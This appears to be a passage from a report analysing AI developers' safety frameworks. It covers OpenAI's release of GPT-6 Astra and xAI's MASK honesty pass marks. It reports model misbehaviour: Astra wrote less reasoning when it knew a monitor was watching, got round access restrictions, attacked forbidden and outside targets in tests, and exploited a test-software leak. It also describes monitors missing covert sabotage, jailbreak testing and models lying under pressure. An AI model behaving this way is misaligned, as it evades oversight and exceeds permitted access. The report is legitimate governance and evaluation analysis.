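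The framework covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level opens a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

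### From a test score to a decision

Before deployment, every model the framework covers goes through a set of automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff then put the scores into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them.

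The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, or SAG, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation such as an attack by human experts, a laboratory study or tests by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each with safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

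| Step | Who decides | What OpenAI fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable evaluations | a program | the tests and their indicative thresholds |
| Level of capability | the SAG | a description in words |
| Adequacy of safeguards | the SAG | that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Release | chief executive or delegate | nothing further |

Only the first row can be checked by a machine. The SAG doesn't have to find a model dangerous when a score is above its mark, because the finding also reflects "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how sound the test was. If every score is below its mark, the SAG "may" conclude that the model is safe enough to need no further action, but it can still order a deep dive.

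The SAG is not independent of the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without it, since the group has no power to "filibuster". Under the framework, the SAG should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A board committee can review decisions, but only the full board can reverse them and so overrule the chief executive.

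AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version clearer than the previous one on how tests and safeguards fit together, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hardly mentioned how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI promises to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the framework does not specify any.

OpenAI also loosened its testing schedule. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to test at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version sets no fixed interval and ties testing mainly to deployments. It adds a test during training only if OpenAI's own forecasts suggest that the model could cause severe harm before release.

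### What the marks decided in biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, uses indicative thresholds in its biology results. Four tests of problem-solving in laboratory work bear on the High level, which a model reaches if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Three of the thresholds are based on the 80th percentile of expert scores, and the fourth, for tacit knowledge, is based on the experts' most common answers.

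| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16 more. Its raw score is below the mark, but its adjusted score is above it. OpenAI uses the adjusted score, which is the cautious choice. Otherwise, a developer could lower a model's measured ability, and so pass a capability gate more easily, by training it to refuse more often.

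Three of Astra's four adjusted scores were above their marks, and OpenAI treated the model as High in biology. It doesn't say how many marks a model has to exceed. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later that month, exceeded only two of the four on the scores OpenAI reported, but it treated them as High too. These judgements are cautious, but outsiders couldn't have derived them from a published rule and can't tell whether exceeding one mark would be enough.

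The marks are less exact than they look. The 36.4% figure comes from only 12 experts, so it depends on how the best two or three happened to do. OpenAI also thinks models may have saturated two of the four tests and is considering retiring them.

At the Critical level, which concerns helping experts design new threats, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests with three new ones and found that Astra scored below the marks on all four tests. It set the new marks partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, calls them preliminary and expects to change them. The company says it was already working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, but it doesn't say when it fixed the marks. A dated record would show whether it chose them before it saw the scores.

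One of the retired tests leaked information about its answers, a flaw that no pass mark could have corrected. Each problem offered five candidate proteins, and the testers did not tell the model that exactly one was right. Some earlier checkpoints inferred this from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts; comparing scores with the pass mark alone would not have revealed it.

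### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

The framework contains a clause on what it calls marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and three conditions then apply:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
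- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm if attackers can use another model instead. An attacker who can download an unguarded model has little reason to spend weeks trying to get past OpenAI's filters. Writing the exception down in advance is better than inventing it under pressure. The duty to acknowledge it publicly resembles the announcement METR wanted from any company that passed its own limit.

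The clause requires OpenAI to be more careful than the least careful developer but sets no fixed minimum, so one reckless release can lower the standard for everyone who adopts a similar clause. Each company could correctly argue that its own release adds little to an existing risk.

A rival's release can also influence OpenAI without the marginal-risk clause. Under the framework, the SAG is to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require public acknowledgement of that step. In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI argued that its safeguards were strong enough and did not rely on the clause.

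### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

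| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability; paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| 18 August | Described stricter isolation and monitoring; said it would revise the framework | A new version expected before any model reaches Critical |
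| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development |
| 1 September | Found that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release | Judgement by the SAG, decision by the leadership |
| 3 September | Released Astra | Publication of results and reasons |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion the night before announcing it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion to tests over the previous few days and to expert assessments. The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of the weights and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

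OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave the details. Work that ran model-written code now needed stronger isolation, and a single break-in was no longer supposed to give access to the internet or other internal networks. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. A significant number of Astra projects remained paused until staff could move them to the new systems.

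News reports linked these steps to a two-week pause in training, but the threshold did not trigger the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that it followed the Hugging Face incident, in which a different unreleased model had broken into another company's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time that OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, but these were for future versions of Astra, not the one it was about to release.

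### Did OpenAI follow its own text?

On 7 August, OpenAI paused the Astra development activities that fell short of its new security requirements and continued the rest. Whether this broke the framework depends on which of two ways its text is read.

One question is when the duty to halt begins. Until 1 September, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. If the duty begins when the company finds that a model has reached the threshold, it began after the new safeguards were in place, when there was nothing left to halt. That reading makes the rule nearly useless, because a company could keep working for as long as its investigation lasted. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, which suggests it meant to act before it was certain. Its conduct in August was closer to this stricter reading.

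The other concerns what would end a halt. The text requires OpenAI only to have "specified" the safeguards, not to have built them. On the most literal reading, a sufficiently detailed list would have been enough, and OpenAI published an outline on the first day. In practice it went further and kept work paused until that work met the new requirements. But the framework's appendix on security and safeguards describes only the High level, and OpenAI had published no Critical standard, so nobody outside the company could judge whether the August measures met one.

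OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but that did not happen. On 18 August the company was still promising a revision, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was in progress. In September, OpenAI released Astra under the definitions of April 2025, and that version still appears to be the latest. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. That document did not update the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) wrote there "remains the foundation" of its approach.

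The word "expect" makes this a forecast, not a promise, so OpenAI did not strictly break a commitment. The timing still matters, because the update was the natural place to say what Critical safeguards had to achieve. If OpenAI had written it before Astra existed, it would have set that standard without knowing which safeguards it could have ready by September.

### A perfect score that settled little

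Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI said in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" the test. For several reasons, the perfect score was weaker evidence that Astra had crossed a threshold than it seemed.

The scoring makes 100% easy to reach. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in one widely used piece of browser software. A model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks for it. A model with a 40% chance of success on every attempt would earn full marks on about 92% of the flaws. Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so the test could not measure any gain from more effort.

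All 41 flaws were also already public, so Astra may have seen them during training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI found an example in the transcripts. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different public flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI's scoring counted this as a success. The ability to exploit known flaws is dangerous, since attackers use them too, but the Critical threshold describes the ability to find new ones.

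OpenAI therefore built an internal version with 20 serious flaws in the same software that had become public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results alongside those for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| Internal version, 20 newer flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |

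Astra looks about a quarter better than its predecessor on the older flaws and does more than three times as well on the newer ones. The public test understated the gap between the two models because Astra could not score any higher on it.

Contamination probably explains only part of the drop from 100% to 39%. The newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI describes the 39% as a rate of complete success, whereas the 100% also includes credit for partial progress. Twenty tasks is also a very small sample. If a model solved 8 of 20 independent tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 19% to 64%, so the test could not reliably show whether the model met a pass mark anywhere in that range.

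During this test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. This was the most important evidence the test produced, but the score was not meant to record it, because OpenAI had designed the set to measure work on recently disclosed flaws.

The deciding evidence came from experts. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system and told it to break in. They supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to try again on that version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

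A person had to examine the result because an automated test would have recorded the first attack as a success against a protected target, when the target was missing protections. But this kind of supervision is slow, and it covered only a few targets.

Results from outside testers were more mixed. Irregular, a security company, tried Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's system card, it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems".

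OpenAI declared the threshold met, although the threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems" and OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not many. Its judgement was stricter than its wording required. A machine-checkable rule based on Irregular's hardest challenges would have classed the model as below Critical.

OpenAI gives no numerical pass mark for Critical cyber capability in the system card, although the framework attaches indicative thresholds to automated tests in general. It had also retired the tests it used for the High level, because models had saturated two of them and it preferred newer methods to the third. One replacement, SRE-Bench, tests how well models can work out what a program does without its source code, and Astra already solved 99.2% of the tasks when given four tries. To fix a cyber pass mark in advance,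 OpenAI would have to keep producing new tasks and set the mark for each batch before testing a model on it.

### Were the safeguards good enough?

Once a model is Critical, its release depends on its safeguards, and OpenAI again published results without pass marks. Without any filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of prompts designed to extract forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. To catch prompts that get past the model, OpenAI relies on classifiers that block harmful answers, account monitoring, and bans.

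Four outside companies attacked the whole system with more information than ordinary users have, including feedback on which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them before release. The results are encouraging, but no published rule specified how long the system had to withstand jailbreak attempts.

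OpenAI also limited who could use the model's most dangerous abilities. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, compared with 92% through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security workers. Most users therefore received a model with much less usable attacking ability than the one that had crossed the threshold.

Monitoring was the weakest part of the case. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down incriminating reasoning. In one experiment, testers told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. They did not ask it to hide anything, but it wrote much less, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them, but in other tests of covert sabotage,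 that kind of monitor sometimes missed what the model had done.

If a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's framework requires the argument for those safeguards to hold despite that ability. In the system card, OpenAI answers that the main protection is the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, and that monitoring is an additional protection. The argument for release therefore rests largely on tests of behaviour, the kind of gate that developers have done least to specify.

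### Blocking evaluations before internal use

A model can harm the company that developed it before any customer sees it. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" (*Safety overview*, 2026). A model has to pass a blocking evaluation before work can continue, so this is a binding gate by design, and it applies earlier than a release gate. After passing, Astra models go through a period of restricted use before more of OpenAI's staff can use them as coding assistants.

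OpenAI has not published which tests block a model, what score counts as a pass or who can override a failure. Its published alignment results show how much those choices matter. One test placed a tempting but forbidden target next to a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55% of attempts and Astra in none. Another measured how often the model looked for a way around a warning or an access restriction. Astra did so in 19% of attempts, down from 64%. If the gate had required zero failures, Astra would have passed the first test and failed the second.

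The UK AI Security Institute found further failures in a simulated cybersecurity exercise. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. A pass mark of zero attacks would have blocked the model in both cases, while a limit of 1% would have allowed its release in the second. The institute noted that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which makes these figures harder to interpret.

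OpenAI now wants similar evidence before large training runs. While its largest planned run was on hold, it did smaller ones to check how models behaved and to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This resembles a safety case for a training run instead of a product, with the small runs as evidence that the large one will be safe. The evidence is limited because a larger run may produce behaviour that did not appear in the smaller ones. When OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, it said the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not publish a criterion that the results had to meet.

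*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, questions how much such checks can establish in the time available. It quotes OpenAI as saying that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August. By 1 September, according to the commentary, OpenAI was running 10,000 copies of that model at once on a famous mathematical problem. The commentary argues that nobody could have known by then whether the model was aligned. If OpenAI ran its blocking evaluations on the model before using it this way, it had about four days to do so.

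### A costly delay, or a standard written to fit?

There is good evidence that the threshold changed what OpenAI did. The company announced an uncomfortable finding within a day, before it had to, and treated its own uncertainty as a reason to act. It accepted a 20% monitoring overhead, left many projects paused, and said that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It then declared Astra Critical on evidence it could have disputed. If the framework had been only for show, OpenAI could easily have called the model High, as it had every strong model since February.

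It is harder to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, but told reporters that the wider changes were not simply a reaction to it. The two causes overlapped for most of August. OpenAI never published a planned release date for Astra, so outsiders can't measure how late it was.

The same dates also support a sceptical reading. OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model, devised the safeguards and judged them sufficient. It released Astra 27 days after its first warning and only two days after the announcement that Astra was Critical. The leadership that made the decision also appoints the members of the SAG, which recommended it. The full Safeguards Report is confidential, partly for the good reason that publishing it would help attackers, so the public has only a summary.

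Speed alone doesn't show that the judgement was wrong, since OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each model since February, and a company that prepares well should be able to move quickly. The more serious objection is that on 7 August nobody outside the company could have named a result that would keep Astra from being released. The capability threshold predated the model and served as a tripwire. But OpenAI worked out the standard for the safeguards in the following weeks, while building them, for a model it already intended to sell.

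Along with its warning, OpenAI could have published the refusal rate it would require, how many hours outside attackers would have to try without success, and the share of covert attacks its monitors would have to catch. Some of those figures would have been guesses, and OpenAI might have had to amend them before September. But readers could then have compared the results of 1 September with a standard OpenAI had set before seeing them.

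## Benchmark scores as published pass marks: xAI and Magic

OpenAI released Astra without publishing the results it required from the model's safeguards. Two other developers had already put such figures in their policies. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, tied its safety work to a programming benchmark in 2024. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, set two test scores as its criteria for release. Anyone could compare these pass marks with a model's published scores, but it was much harder to say what a passing score meant.

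### xAI's two pass marks

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that applied only to future models, and promised an update within three months. The update took six. In the finished *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) set a pass mark for each of the two dangers it covered:

- for malicious use, the system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", which are questions about biology and chemistry from a private set that xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio;
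- for loss of control, the model's dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

The framework also lists four public tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking skill, but sets no pass mark for them. xAI (2025) kept the framework's two pass marks when it revised the document in December to comply with a new California law.

xAI does not say in either version why it chose the numbers, who chose them or what happens if a model fails. Both versions state that the benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI's example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might release to trusted defenders, but the clause is not limited to such cases, and xAI sets out no procedure for using it to override a failed test.

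### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so a test of honesty has to find out what the model believes. In MASK, the tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and records its answer. The tester then asks about the same fact in separate, neutral conversations and compares the answers.

In an invented item of this type, the model writes publicity for a museum whose posters claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a visitor asks whether that is true. In a separate conversation, the tester simply asks whether someone on the Moon could see the wall with the naked eye.

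| Answer to the neutral question | Answer to the visitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Lie |
| Yes | Yes | Mistake |
| No | Avoids the question | Not a lie |
| Changes each time | Yes | Not a lie, because the model has no settled belief |

In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A model can therefore lower its rate by dodging questions or by giving inconsistent answers to the neutral questions used to establish its beliefs. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of 1,000 questions and contradicts 400 of those beliefs. Its rate is 40%, although it lied on half the questions where it had a consistent belief.

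### The scores from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

| Model | Date | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1, thinking | November 2025 | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, non-thinking | November 2025 | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | April 2026 | none | not reported |
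| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, failed the test about a week after xAI published the framework, and xAI released it anyway. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* recounts xAI's reasoning that people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. The post points out that the pass mark applied to deployment "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case". The model's intended use may be a good reason to worry less about its honesty, but xAI could have written an exception for coding models beforehand.

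Grok 4.1 passed in both modes, but only narrowly in the thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. With 1,000 questions, a score of 49% has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 52%, so the true rate could have been on either side of the 50% pass mark. If the framework had required the upper bound to be below 50%, xAI could have released only the non-thinking mode, whose interval is about 43% to 49%. xAI wrote in the model card that honesty training had reduced the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies, although both modes scored worse than Grok 4. It may have meant a comparison with a version that lacked this training, but it published no score for such a version.

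xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement on a "modified version" of MASK but does not describe the modification. In multi-agent mode, several copies of the model work together. xAI gave no score for that mode because MASK replaces the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which interferes with the instructions each copy receives. Although this is a real technical obstacle, the December framework was in force, and xAI deployed the mode without a score on the test it used as a criterion for deployment.

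xAI's results for restricted queries are harder to check against its pass mark. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported how often its input filter, which screens questions before they reach the model, missed restricted ones. When users asked directly, the filter missed 3% of biology questions and no chemistry questions. When attackers added text designed to fool it, it missed 20% of biology questions and 12% of chemistry questions. The model can still refuse a question that the filter misses, so these figures are upper limits on the answer rate. Grok 4.1 therefore met the 1-in-20 mark for direct questions, but the card doesn't show whether it met the mark under attack, or whether the mark applied there. For Grok 4.20, xAI gave no figure and wrote only that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests".

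On 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that contains neither number and names no benchmark. xAI now promises to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, whereas in 2025 it stated no consequence for failing to meet its numbers. The final decision "also reflects an overall judgment", and the new text mentions "risk tiers" and safety margins without defining them. xAI gives no reason in the framework for dropping the marks. It was not about to fail the one on honesty, since its latest score was far below the 50% limit.

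The company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, still runs a version of the test, called MASK-Rectified. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". MASK-Rectified does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is reasonable, because writing a villain's lines is not an attempt to deceive anyone. But many of the questions that pressure the model also give it a role, so the new grading can lower the score sharply without any change in the model. SpaceXAI did not publish a comparison of one model graded both ways, which could have shown how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% was due to honesty.

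SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the rate nearly tripled, to 1.90%, a figure it corrected five days after publication. An increase of that size might matter, but a pass mark of 50% is too high to detect it. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), SpaceXAI's launch announcement for its newest model on general release, contains no MASK score.

### Where a pass mark comes from

Stelling and colleagues describe how a company should set a pass mark. The company first states the most harm it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then works out how a model could cause that harm, and chooses marks for capability and safeguards that keep the risk below the limit by some margin. Readers can then see whether a later change to the mark also raises the accepted risk. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating such a limit.

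The calculation for restricted queries might look like this:

highest acceptable answer rate = catastrophes tolerated per year / (serious requests per year × chance that an answer leads to a catastrophe)

Suppose a company tolerates one catastrophe in a thousand years, expects 1,000 serious requests a year and thinks that one answer in 10,000 would lead to disaster. The highest acceptable rate of answering such requests is then 0.001 / (1,000 × 0.0001) = 0.01, or 1 in 100. Under the same assumptions, xAI's mark of 1 in 20 would allow a catastrophe every 200 years. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones to within a factor of ten. But if a company published its guesses, critics could dispute the number of requests or the chance of disaster separately, rather than only saying that 1 in 20 seems too high or too low.

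Such a calculation is hard even to begin for MASK, because nobody has shown how often a model that lies to a museum visitor would also deceive its developer about something dangerous. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That may be slightly overstated, since a model that readily says what it believes to be false is harder to supervise. But a model could tell the truth on every item and still sabotage its developer's work, and a model that flatters museum visitors may be harmless.

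The timing suggests a simpler origin for the 50% mark. xAI dated the framework and the Grok 4 model card the same day, so it probably knew that Grok 4 had scored 43% when it published the mark. A developer can set a mark slightly above its current model's score as a promise that later models won't do much worse. xAI didn't describe its mark that way, however, and Grok 4.1 scored six points worse in one mode and still passed.

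Developers can also use human performance as a reference, as OpenAI did for its biology tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories, experts averaged 22% and Grok 4.1 scored 61%. xAI cautioned that specialists in the exact topic of a question would probably beat the expert average. But it also wrote that it introduced its biology and chemistry filters in response to results of this kind. xAI therefore added safeguards because of tests that had no pass mark, even though failing a test that had one did not stop a release.

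### Magic's trigger

Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy*, from July 2024, used a benchmark score as an early warning. Unlike xAI's marks, Magic's threshold had a consequence. If one of the company's models exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, Magic would have to adopt a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities, with planned safeguards, before it developed the model much further or released it.

LiveCodeBench is a set of programming competition problems. Its maintainers keep adding dated problems, so testers can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ended. When Magic wrote its policy, the best public models scored below or around the mark. OpenAI released o1-mini two months later. In DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model, o1-mini scored 53.8% and R1 scored 65.9%. Magic's trigger applied only to its own models, so these results did not oblige anyone to act.

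By then, a model's LiveCodeBench score revealed little about how dangerous it was. OpenAI rated o1-mini a low risk in both cybersecurity and autonomy under its framework at the time. Competition problems are short and self-contained, with answers a program can check, whereas a cyberattack requires a model to explore an unfamiliar system and recover from mistakes over many steps. An early warning should come before the danger does, so a false alarm would only have made Magic run some tests earlier than necessary. A model that became dangerous through skills LiveCodeBench doesn't measure would have been a worse problem, because it might never have set off the trigger. METR still counted Magic among the twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025.

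### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens, and each can undermine a gate.

**Regressional.** A score is partly luck, so whoever selects the best score also selects good luck. Suppose a developer tests several checkpoints on 1,000 MASK questions. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.6 percentage points (one standard deviation). If the checkpoints' true rates differ by only 1 point, the share of an apparent lead that is real is

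1² / (1² + 1.6²) ≈ 0.28

A checkpoint that scores 4 points above average is therefore probably only about 1 point better than average. The developer can correct for this by retesting the chosen checkpoint on new questions.

In the **extremal** case, an indicator and a risk rise together over the observed range but not beyond it. Among the models of early 2024, those better at programming puzzles tended to be more capable in general. Developers then trained reasoning models heavily on problems with checkable answers, and puzzle scores rose well past the old range. A pass mark that Magic had based on earlier models no longer corresponded to the same overall ability.

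Training can raise a benchmark score without changing the trait the benchmark is meant to measure, because other things also affect the score. xAI suggested that Grok 4.20 scored better on MASK "possibly due to improved instruction-following". It also reported that following system prompts more closely had made the model more vulnerable to prompts that encourage misuse. In tests with such prompts, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 32% of the time, up from 16% for Grok 4. If xAI's explanation is right, the same change lowered the measured rate of lying and made the model easier to misuse.

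In the **adversarial** case, someone who wants a good result exploits the measure on purpose. Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. In April 2025, an experimental version tuned for conversation placed second on the leaderboard, but the version people could download came 32nd when the site tested it. A model can also game a test by behaving better when it recognises that it is being tested.

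Retesting corrects for luck but not for training on the answers. Such contamination can be accidental, because developers train on much of the internet, which includes public benchmarks. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) examined a benchmark of real software faults by giving models only the description of each fault, without the code. The models named the file containing the fault up to 76% of the time, but at most 53% of the time for projects outside the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular version of that benchmark, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions.

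Training on a leaderboard's own data can have a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a model's win rate on a test resembling Chatbot Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as researchers increased the share of Arena data in its training. The model learned the kinds of questions Arena users ask and the style they like, so no one had to copy any answers.

### How well the defences work

Keeping a test secret protects the answers but prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. xAI had a private set of several thousand harmful requests in six languages, and while testing Grok 4.1 it discovered that earlier model cards had counted only the English ones. Nobody outside the company could have found this error by rerunning the test. An independent organisation could hold the questions instead, so that neither the developer nor the model sees them and someone other than the developer checks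 the scoring.

Several indicators together are harder to game than one. Between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, the MASK score improved, but two other results got much worse. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, Grok 4.1 went along with 14% of tasks in thinking mode and 4% in non-thinking mode, while Grok 4.20 went along with 30%. On AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material a model works with, attackers' success rate was 5% in thinking mode and 1% in non-thinking mode for Grok 4.1, and 33% for Grok 4.20. The test settings may have differed, and xAI did not print the older figures beside the new ones. A gate with a pass mark on each of the three tests could have held the model back or at least required an explanation. Pollanen's calculations showed that extra marks help most when the tests measure different things.

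Replacing old questions with new ones, as LiveCodeBench does, makes it less likely that a model saw them in training, but the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. If an unchanged older model scores 40% on last year's problems and 32% on this year's, the test has become harder. A model must then be more capable than intended to reach a fixed trigger of 50%. Testers can correct for this by running the same reference model on every new batch and adjusting the mark, as long as they publish the method before they test the new model.

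Outside testing gives a developer fewer opportunities to choose a flattering setup. For Grok 4.6, other organisations ran most of the published tests of coding, office work and engineering, which bear on the model's commercial appeal. SpaceXAI ran nearly all the safety tests itself, including MASK-Rectified, though unnamed outside evaluators corroborated its cyber results. For Grok 4.20, xAI gave outside testers an early version of the model, so their findings did not necessarily apply to the released version. A gate should require outside testers to test the final checkpoint, identified by its hash.

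### The case for a crude public number

The critics are right that passing xAI's marks was poor evidence of safety. A model that lied on 49% of the questions passed, and the company could change the test, leave out a mode or release a model that failed.

The numbers were still useful, because outsiders could check them. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* used xAI's own figures to report that the new model was less honest than its predecessor, and that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, had risen from 7% to 19% in one mode and 23% in the other. A journalist needed neither access to the model nor technical training to report this. Critics could also show that Grok Code Fast 1 had missed the pass mark, because its 71.9% was above the limit of half. If the framework had only promised an "acceptable" level of honesty,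 xAI could have called the same result acceptable.

A crude numerical limit works best as a minimum standard that a company should easily meet, with a duty to explain publicly if it doesn't. The company can still use better private tests and expert judgement to decide whether a model that meets the standard is safe. The limit should be strict enough to be informative. For example, after Grok 4.20 scored 27%, xAI could have lowered its limit from 50% to 30%. It would then have had to explain publicly if a later model lost that improvement.

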